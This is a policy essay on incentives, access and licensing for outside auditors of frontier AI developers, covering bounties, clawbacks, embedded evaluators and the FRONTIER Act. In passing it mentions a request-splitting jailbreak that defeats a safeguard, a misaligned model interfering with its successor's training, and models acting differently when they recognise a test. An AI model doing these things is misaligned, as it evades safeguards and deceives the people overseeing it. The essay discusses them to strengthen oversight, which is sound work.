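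It is unclear how large the reward must be to make good auditing worthwhile. By the published formula, it must exceed 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8, when developers are always unsafe. But the article's appendix shows that good auditing is worthwhile in that case at a reward of 2. That would make sense if the government judged each developer separately, since the threshold would then be 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

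In the model, the detection rate can also be too high, because very good auditors deter developers from moving fast even where risks are low. A detection rate of about 60% works best when auditors slow the developers they catch to half speed. If auditors turned out to be much better than that, Bova and colleagues would lighten the penalties, except where outsiders could be badly harmed.

Bova and colleagues then compare clawbacks with a public regulator that audits developers directly. The regulator also detects 60% of unsafe developers but never becomes complacent, so it deters all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, which private auditors fail to do. However, it also keeps slowing developers where the risk is low. Bova and colleagues think this drawback makes private auditors the better choice, at least when the government doesn't know how dangerous a technology is. Private auditors stop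 investing when they can't deter anyone, but the public regulator in the model isn't allowed to stop.

This is a weak argument against public regulators, because the basic model measures society's welfare only by developers' earnings. In one illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that language models carry a disaster risk of about 50% and that skipping precautions makes developers four times as fast. The dilemma zone then begins only at a risk of 75%, so a 50% risk of disaster counts as worth taking. When they add large harms to outsiders, for example a fifth of the benefit of getting the technology as soon as possible, clawbacks improve welfare much more. Once those harms are large enough, over-regulation hardly matters, and the public regulator's main disadvantage would shrink for the same reason.

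A government that uses clawbacks also has to watch developers closely enough to discover what private auditors missed, which requires many of the skills a public regulator would need.

### When developers can't see an auditor's quality

The case against bounties depends on who moves first. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) analyses a game in which an inspector decides whether to check and another player decides whether to break a rule. When the inspector moves first, a larger reward for enforcement leads to more violations. This supports Bova and colleagues' result in a more general setting.

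If neither side can see what the other has chosen, larger bounties do reduce misconduct. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study this version of the game with one AI model that answers questions and another that checks the answers. In equilibrium, there is just enough misconduct for checking to break even. With the costs and detection rate from Bova and colleagues' model, this happens when

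*R* × 0.6 × (share of developers that are unsafe) = 1.

A bounty of 2 would leave about 83% of developers unsafe, a bounty of 5 about 33%, and a bounty of 20 about 8%. No bounty could reduce the share to zero, because auditors would have no reason to check if every developer were safe.

Heavier fines don't reduce misconduct in this game. Auditors check just often enough that the expected fine equals the developer's gain. If cheating brings in $100 million and the fine is $500 million, auditors catch 20% of cheats. If the fine doubles, they check less often and catch only 10%, while developers cheat as often as before. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that rewards for developers and auditors have to be set together.

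Real developers probably fall between these cases. They may not know at first how good an auditor is, but they can learn. Marinovic and Szydlowski model people who manipulate results partly to test their monitor. Those who repeatedly go undetected conclude that the monitor is ineffective and manipulate more. AI developers could learn quickly, because there are only a handful of auditors and each works closely with a developer's staff. Bova and colleagues' assumption therefore seems reasonable for auditors that a developer has dealt with before, but less so for a new one on a short visit.

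In an experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also trained one small language model to write programs or decline the task, and another to write tests that would expose bugs. With fixed rewards, about 60% of the first model's responses were still wrong programs at the end of training. When software kept adjusting both models' rewards based on the results, the figure fell from 62% to 29%. On a separate set of problems, the model trained with adjusted rewards again made fewer errors, but it declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall than one trained with fixed rewards. The researchers ran each version only once and didn't compare bounties with clawbacks. The experiment gives some reason to revise auditors' pay as behaviour changes, though no government could revise it 80 times, as the software did.

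In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played regulators, developers and users in a game. When users made their trust conditional, developers and regulators seemed more inclined to defect. This conflicts with earlier modelling in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), in which safe development required users to trust developers only if regulators were effective. Language models' choices in a game are weak evidence about how companies would act.

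### Why the number of catches can mislead

A government that knows only how many unsafe developers an auditor has caught may not be able to tell whether the auditing was strict or lax. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) shows that this number can be the same in both cases.

Suppose 100 developers' gains from cheating range evenly from zero to the size of the fine. If auditors catch 20% of cheats, 80 developers gain more from cheating than they expect to lose in fines, and auditors catch 16 of them. If auditors catch 80%, only 20 developers gain from cheating, and auditors still catch 16. The government sees 16 catches either way and has to pay the same bounties, so auditors will choose the lax approach because it costs them less.

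Catches peak at 25, when 50 developers cheat and auditors detect half of them. Stricter auditing costs more and produces fewer catches, so no bounty scheme can induce it, however much money the government has. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that there is a limit to how strict an audit bounties can induce under fairly general conditions. They also find that a heavier fine can lower this limit so much that misconduct increases.

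Bounties lead to some auditing in this example but none in Bova and colleagues' model. In that model, a good auditor deters every responsive developer at once, so it has nothing left to catch and earns no bounties. If developers vary, some will keep cheating and auditors can keep earning bounties for catching them.

The American health programme Medicare, for example, hired private auditors to look for unnecessary hospital spending and paid them a contingency fee based on the payments they corrected (Shi 2022, early draft). In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) estimates that each dollar spent on monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from deterring future spending, and Shi found no evidence that the monitoring harmed patients' health.

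Medicare's auditors could check large numbers of past claims, and hospitals were unlikely to stop making questionable ones altogether. This may be why deterrence didn't put the auditors out of business. Bounties might also work for frequent, minor breaches by AI companies, such as incomplete incident reports. Bounties are a poor way to pay auditors to search for rare flaws that could cause a catastrophe, because a government wants them to keep looking even if they find none for years.

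Bounties could backfire with auditors who care about safety for its own sake, as many non-profit evaluators presumably do. Such auditors may already be strict enough to deter nearly all developers from misbehaving. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that an auditor this strict responds to a larger bounty by checking less, because more developers then misbehave and the auditor can catch more of them.

#### The case for bounties

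Bounties can discourage bribery, an advantage that Bova and colleagues' model leaves out. Klerman describes a 1974 argument by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. If law enforcers keep the fines offenders pay, they have no reason to accept a bribe smaller than the fine, and an offender has no reason to offer a larger one.

Clawback pay offers much less protection. If it is worth $1.2 million to an auditor, a developer that stands to gain $50 million from a launch can easily afford to compensate the auditor for losing it. But a bounty as large as a major fine would strongly tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate flaws, and Bova and colleagues warn that this could destroy trust in auditing.

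*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) deals with this problem by combining rewards for success with penalties for wrongful arrest. In its model, the right balance between the two minimises theft. Bova and colleagues found that mixed pay performs badly, but their model has no false accusations, and their mixed pay includes no penalty for them. A government that used bounties would need to check auditors' accusations as well as their clean reports.

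### Finding out what an auditor missed

Clawbacks have their own weakness. In the model, the government always discovers that a poor auditor has missed something. In practice a hidden flaw might never cause an incident, or might do so years later. Let *v* be the chance that the government learns of a miss in time to take the money back. The minimum reward then becomes

*R* > *C* / (*v* × (1 − *q*ₚ²)).

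Suppose a good audit costs $1 million more than a poor one and poor auditors catch nobody. The reward must then exceed $1 million if discovery is certain, $2 million if the chance of discovery is 50%, $5 million if it is 20%, and $20 million if it is 5%. For six developers, a 20% chance would mean paying auditors more than $30 million a year. That isn't much for a national government, but it is several times what better audits cost, and auditors would lobby to keep it.

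The government would also have to delay payment, because an auditor could spend the money or close down before anyone discovered a miss. The delay would be hard on small auditors. Good auditors would face some risk too, since even in the model they miss 40% of unsafe developers. Bova and colleagues accept that private firms may not want a business in which they could lose everything over one missed flaw.

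Governments could also fine auditors that negligently fail to prevent a disaster. In the model, a large enough fine eliminates poor auditing for all but the lowest risks. It can be smaller than the fine needed to deter a developer, because the auditor has less to gain from a reckless launch. But if careful auditors also expected to pay it, they might leave the market.

#### Planted flaws

Instead of waiting for incidents, a government could hide flaws for auditors to find. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) works out how to pay a monitor who is tested this way.

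In Rahman's example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to check the till each night. A bonus for reporting missing money, or for reporting that none is missing, would encourage Bob to make that report without looking. So Ann sometimes takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his pay. American airport security uses a similar method, adding images of bombs to the pictures on baggage inspectors' screens.

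The government could arrange for 10% of the AI models that auditors examine to contain a planted flaw. Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million and always reveals whether there is a planted flaw. The auditor receives $10 million for correctly reporting a flaw and $1.11 million for correctly reporting none. Careful work brings in 0.1 × $10 million + 0.9 × $1.11 million, or about $2 million, which leaves about $1 million after costs. An auditor that skips the work and always gives the same answer, whether "flaw" or "no flaw", also makes about $1 million. Slightly larger payments would make careful work the most profitable choice. The payments would have to be larger still if careful auditors sometimes missed planted flaws.

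This could prevent the relapse that clawbacks allow, because auditors would have something to find even if every developer were safe. The scheme would need to change for AI, because a model may also contain real flaws that nobody planted, and the government shouldn't withhold pay from an auditor for finding one that it can confirm. Somebody at the developer would probably have to help plant the flaws and could tell the auditor where they were. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme fails if the monitor and the people being monitored collude in this way.

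### A market with few developers

There are far fewer than 50 frontier developers. When Bova and colleagues reduce the number to 10, clawbacks still lower the risk, but by less. Chance has more influence on which strategy spreads in a small group, so developers' behaviour becomes more erratic. Fewer auditors are then good in the dilemma zone, where good auditors are most useful, and more are good where the risk is low. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference in the model, but the model doesn't include competition between auditors.

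Imitation may also be a poor description of how a few large companies behave, since they have strategists and lawyers who can work out how an auditor's pay will affect its conduct. This objection doesn't undermine the preference for clawbacks, because the minimum-reward formula applies to companies that think ahead and doesn't depend on the number of developers. A more serious problem is that a few developers and auditors who meet every year could collude, which none of the calculations account for.

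### Bug bounties

Many technology companies, including OpenAI, run *bug bounty* programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Bova and colleagues reject bounty pay, which looks similar, but they cite evidence that bug bounty programmes consistently find flaws and cost only about as much as hiring a few more engineers.

The main difference is that when somebody finds a flaw, the company usually only has to repair it. The company set up the programme to find flaws, so it has little reason to hide them from good researchers or to behave well only while they are looking. Better researchers also find more flaws and earn more, whereas in the auditing model better auditors lose money unless the government steps in.

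A bug bounty might well attract someone who discovers that splitting a forbidden request into pieces gets round the flawed model's safeguard. It wouldn't reveal whether the company's engineers already knew, or whether managers had overruled them. Bova and colleagues therefore don't regard bug bounties as a substitute for audits. They also warn that bug bounties would work less well if a regulator punished companies directly for what researchers reported, because developers would then have the same reason to adapt to the people checking them as they have under bounty pay.

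## What auditors may see and publish

An auditor would depend on the developer for most of its evidence even if a public fund chose the auditor, paid it well and planted flaws for it to find. The developer owns the model, the logs and the bug reports, and employs the engineers who could explain them. It can therefore influence an audit without paying anyone, by controlling what the auditor can see.

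### Influence without payment

Auditors usually get access because a developer invites them. Apollo Research (2026) wrote in May that several frontier companies had voluntarily let outside evaluators test models before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, also leaves the initiative with developers. It says they may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, given the model, its use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. These criteria are sensible, but developers apply them themselves.

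The developer can also choose the kind of assessment. The Forum distinguishes *confirmatory* assessments, which check whether the developer ran its tests properly and drew sound conclusions, from *robustness* assessments, which use independent methods. In the imaginary case, a confirmatory assessor might verify that the model refused nearly all of ten thousand dangerous requests. A robustness assessor would be more likely to try splitting a dangerous request into pieces.

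A short testing window lowers the chance of detection. Suppose each day of testing gives an auditor a 10% chance of finding the flaw. After *t* days, the chance that it has found the flaw is

*q* = 1 − 0.9^*t*.

The auditor has a 27% chance of finding the flaw in three days of testing and a 77% chance in two weeks. Launching with the flaw was worth a net $50 million to the developer, so the fine needed to deter it is about $185 million with the three-day test and $65 million with the two-week test. If the developer cuts the test from two weeks to three days, it reduces its expected penalty by almost two-thirds, whatever fine the legislature has set.

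UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said in an early account of its testing that it needed enough time before a model's release to check its results and report them to the developer. It considered doing most of the testing on a similar model that was available earlier, but how similar the two models would have to be was an open scientific question.

More time doesn't help an auditor whose access is too limited. If it can send the model only single messages, it will never find a flaw that appears only over several. Even unlimited use of the finished model would not show that the engineers already knew about the flaw. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then, staff may have been using the model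 inside the company for a long time, and a misaligned model could, for example, have interfered with the training of its successor. Tests of the model also reveal little about whether the company monitors every place where it runs, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research points out that a final test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

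Developers can weaken later tests by keeping records of earlier ones. If a company stores an evaluator's requests, it can train the next model to refuse those requests but few others. UK AISI suggested guarantees that companies would not log its tests. Anthropic says external evaluations of its models use settings, where available, that prevent the company from storing the content.

Confidentiality terms and publication rights determine how much of what an auditor learns reaches anyone else. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and vetoed publication of the three unfavourable ones, the public would see seven favourable reports, all of them honest, and have no way to know about the others. If the auditors could announce each veto, readers would know that a report had been withheld, and the developer would have to consider whether blocking it would be more embarrassing than publishing the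 finding.

Finally, the developer can choose not to invite an auditor back, without threatening anyone or giving a reason. There are so few frontier developers that losing access to one cuts an auditor off from a large part of the field.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor saw and how much it accepted on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking and examine the company's systems, decisions and risks as a whole.

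| | What the auditor examines | What it takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Much of what the company tells it | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
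| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Very little | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor testing the flawed model might discover that split requests get through the safeguard. The auditor would have to trust that the documents it received were complete and that customers would get the same model it had tested. An AAL-2 auditor could also interview the engineers and read the records of the launch decision, and so might learn that managers knew about the flaw and overruled the people who wanted to fix it. But the company could still fool this auditor by deleting the bug reports and telling its engineers what to say.

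An AAL-4 audit is supposed to catch a company that lies this thoroughly. The auditor would presumably need to confirm for itself which model the company's computers were running and that nobody had altered the logs. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet possible, for technical and organisational reasons. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and trials. Until that work succeeds, every audit of a frontier developer depends partly on the developer's honesty, so penalties for misleading an auditor are especially important at AAL-1 and AAL-2.

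The levels make it harder to pass off a narrow evaluation as a full audit, provided that reports state them prominently. But they measure how confident the auditor can be, and readers may see far less evidence than the auditor did. If most of the evidence from an AAL-2 audit is redacted, the public must still take a great deal on trust.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the best-documented recent test of deeper access. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic announced the details on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help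 malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to study the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian-language coverage of the announcement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The article also says METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

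These terms improve on earlier ones. METR agreed before the announcement to do the review it published on 20 October, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. After hearing from the company, they changed some wording and improved their method but kept all their conclusions.

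METR's larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

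The redaction terms printed at the top of this study are broader than those in the October announcement, possibly because the study began in August. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is why most of the key evidence is missing. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

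METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to judge which of these was more likely. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read it differently, but nobody outside can do the kind of back-check that exposed the auditors in Gujarat.

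The access did produce one finding that outsiders could not have reached. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been literally true, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic let METR publish this criticism, which is some evidence that the arrangement allows unwelcome findings.

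Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI companies' staff, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to METR.

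METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about the early-warning threshold partly answers the charge that the two are too close. The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiner after a bad report, because the examiner works for a regulator with legal powers. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if the relationship soured, though it would lose some reputation by doing so.

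More access also doesn't guarantee good evaluations. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding could achieve little if companies withhold necessary access, evaluators have too few resources, or their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and publish whether each one holds up. An auditor could try to disprove a claim such as "our monitors cover every internal use of the model," and readers would more easily notice a vague report.

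### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns much of what it knows by talking to the developer's staff, so the developer can also influence an audit through its power over those staff. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how quickly this can become a problem. OpenAI had brought in METR, which published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

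ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended the dismissals a week later. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and described a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the three had done.

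The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also raised the fear that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

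Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published. An employee assigned to talk to an evaluator can still reveal something the company had good reason to protect, and no developer could give outsiders deep access if its staff were free to ignore confidentiality rules. But a company might also use those rules to punish employees for being too helpful to evaluators.

The dismissals could make employees less open with auditors, whichever account is right. Employees at OpenAI now know that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with an evaluator, but OpenAI has not said publicly what they did wrong. A cautious engineer would answer only the question asked. In the imaginary case, the auditor would then hear about the flaw only if it knew enough to ask. Developers could reduce this fear by writing down in advance what staff may share with evaluators, and naming someone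 who can decide doubtful cases within a day.

### Protecting evaluators and employees

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets out the terms that many evaluators want. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. Under its terms, evaluators would have full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board, and the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They would also be free to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Some signatories would benefit professionally from these terms, but most of the terms would also help readers judge an audit.

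A *safe harbour* is a promise, in a contract or a law, not to punish people who test a system in good faith. It matters most to researchers who have no contract with the developer. Suppose an academic discovers that splitting requests defeats the safeguard. The experiment may break the company's terms of use, so the company could close the academic's account or threaten to sue. HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a 2024 open letter in which over 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour for AI evaluation. They complained that AI safety research had nothing comparable to the protections for people who look for security flaws in ordinary software, which include companies' own promises, established rules for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

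Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for auditors too, but only for those that follow established good practice. They also want someone to remain liable when something goes wrong. A safe harbour can stop a developer from punishing someone for an experiment, but it doesn't oblige the developer to open its internal records.

*Non-retaliation clauses* protect evaluators that have contracts. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Retaliation is hard to prove because a developer that ends a relationship can always blame its budget or a change of priorities. A fixed term of several years would help, since the evaluator could publish a harsh finding in the first year and still have access in the second. Near the end of the term, though, it would again have to think about renewal.

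*Statutory access* gives an auditor or regulator a legal right to see specified evidence without the developer's invitation, and a developer that refuses commits an offence or pays a fine. Illinois included access rules in its audit requirement. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through a technical interface or other means. Access laws need deadlines as well as penalties, because a company that hands over its logs six months late may already have profited from the launch.

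*Whistleblower protection* protects employees who report wrongdoing. Anthropic describes three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for potential harmful uses of its services, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its own safety policy. These channels are useful when managers would act on a problem if they knew about it, but an employee whose managers are the problem needs somewhere else to report it.

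California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, provides one such route. A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting, with good reason, a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The act does not list outside evaluators, so an engineer who told METR the same thing would need protection from another source. Adding accredited auditors to the list would be a small change that could have a large effect on interviews. It would not protect people who shared secrets unrelated to safety.

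The easiest remedy is to publish the contract terms. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR already begins its reviews by stating who could redact what. If every report opened with its contract terms, customers could see whether an auditor had three days with a finished model or eleven weeks inside the company. The AI Evaluator Forum points to a standard set of terms, AEF-1, which a few evaluators have begun to adopt. A standard also helps an auditor in negotiations, because a developer that wants a secret veto has to ask for an exception.

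### Trade secrets and security

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A rival that learned how Anthropic trains its models could save months of work, and a thief who obtained a model could remove its safeguards. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. An evaluator that works with several developers might hold confidential information about all of them while having a much smaller security budget than any one of them.

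Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers systematically searched its public systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

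Other industries manage this risk while still allowing outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and computer security testers. For AI, they suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarise information too sensitive to share directly, although an auditor would have to check that the summary left nothing important out. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider studying a model's internal workings necessary for finding hidden risks, and they likewise treat security as a problem to solve so that evaluators can do this.

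If METR's staff work on Anthropic's premises and use its laptops, the secrets can stay on Anthropic's systems, but the company could in principle see which files the evaluators open. The contract should limit that monitoring to security staff who have no part in responding to the audit.

Publication needs different safeguards from access. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary or redacted version, and give the full report to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator who had the full report could then check whether the redacted evidence supported the auditor's conclusions.

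Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November study. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

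Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason for not publishing the material was not a reason to withhold it from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A public redaction makes it hard to tell whether a company is protecting itself from competitors or has another motive. Sharing the material confidentially with members of Parliament would not help competitors, because members do not build AI models. If that is Anthropic's only worry, its remaining objection would be that the committee might leak the material.

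## Licensing and inspecting auditors

Even officials who read every audit in full need some power over auditors to act on a bad one. Licensing would give them that power, because an auditor who lost its licence could no longer sell audits. Inspections would help officials decide which auditors should lose their licences.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an ambitious form of licensing in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that private companies do much of the regulating, in four steps:

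1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods seem able to achieve those outcomes.
3. It obliges developers to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets each developer choose which one.
4. It tracks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that do badly.

Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation doesn't hold developers accountable to the public. Under their proposal, elected politicians would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and private regulators would work out how to stay within it. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) in recent American bills are a narrower version of the idea. They assess developers and recommend changes, but mostly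 don't write rules.

Competition should give private regulators a reason to improve. If one regulator builds a tool that automatically splits forbidden requests into pieces in thousands of ways, that regulator can find flaws like the one in the imaginary case faster and more cheaply than its rivals. Developers would switch to it, and the rivals would have to catch up. A government agency that had written an older test into its regulations would have less reason to look for a better one.

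But a developer can also save time and money by switching to a regulator that tests less. Competition of this kind led New York's vehicle inspectors to pass more cars. Competition improves regulation only if the government can tell efficient regulators from lenient ones, which may look the same from outside because both are quick and have satisfied clients.

The threat of losing a licence can offset the temptation to be lenient. Let *K* be the future profit that an auditor expects from its licence, *S* what it gains from one lenient audit, and *u* the chance that this audit costs it the licence. Leniency doesn't pay when

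*u* × *K* > *S*.

In the earlier example of a $1 million client, leniency was worth $400,000 to the auditor. If the auditor has four such clients, its licence is worth $4 million, and a 10% chance of losing it is enough to cancel the gain. If it has only one client, the chance must be 40%.

Large auditors therefore have more to lose, but they are also harder to replace. A government with only two licensed auditors might hesitate to close one, and people have had the same worry about the four largest accounting firms since Arthur Andersen collapsed. If auditors expect the government to hesitate, *u* is close to zero and the size of *K* hardly matters.

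Judging auditors by their clients' accidents also works badly when accidents are rare. Self-driving cars have enough accidents to compare, but catastrophes caused by AI should be very uncommon. Suppose two auditors each have three clients. The careful auditor's clients each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the careless auditor's clients each have a 2% chance. After ten years, the careless auditor has a 55% chance of a spotless record, compared with 74% for the careful one. A government that waited for disasters would usually learn little about which auditor was better, so it also has to examine how auditors work.

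### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed licensing plan for AI auditors is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties increase with their size, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
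|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

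A yearly auditor could truthfully report that a developer had kept its promise even if the promise was weak, as could happen under the White House accord. The IVO, by contrast, would have to consider whether the promise was good enough.

The standard for adequate safeguards is surprisingly loose. They need only ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. The flaw in the imaginary case carried an expected harm of $500 million and would cost $100 million to repair. If the model's expected benefits were $2 billion, it could pass without the repair, even though the repair would clearly be worthwhile. Regulations written under the act could demand more.

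#### Getting and losing a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The official would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

The official would have to revoke the licence if the plan turned out to be misleading, the IVO seriously departed from it, technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, or the IVO lost its independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified were not safe enough, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would protect honest auditors from being punished for their clients' decisions and give them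 a strong reason to report problems in writing.

An IVO would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

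A developer that refused to cooperate could face fines of up to $1 million for each day of each violation. Withholding records from its IVO for 60 days could cost it $60 million, more than the $50 million net gain from launching with the flaw in the imaginary case. Detection would be almost certain because the IVO would know that the developer had refused to provide the records.

IVOs themselves would face much weaker penalties. The House bill forbids them from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. It also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that carelessly missed the flaw would therefore mainly risk its licence and reputation. Developers would still choose their own IVOs, so if the official rarely revoked licences, IVOs could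 win business by being lenient.

The official could order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The official could use this power to run something like Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill does not require it. A rule that a fixed share of assessments, chosen at random, must be repeated would be harder for a busy or timid official to neglect.

#### Support, criticism and prospects

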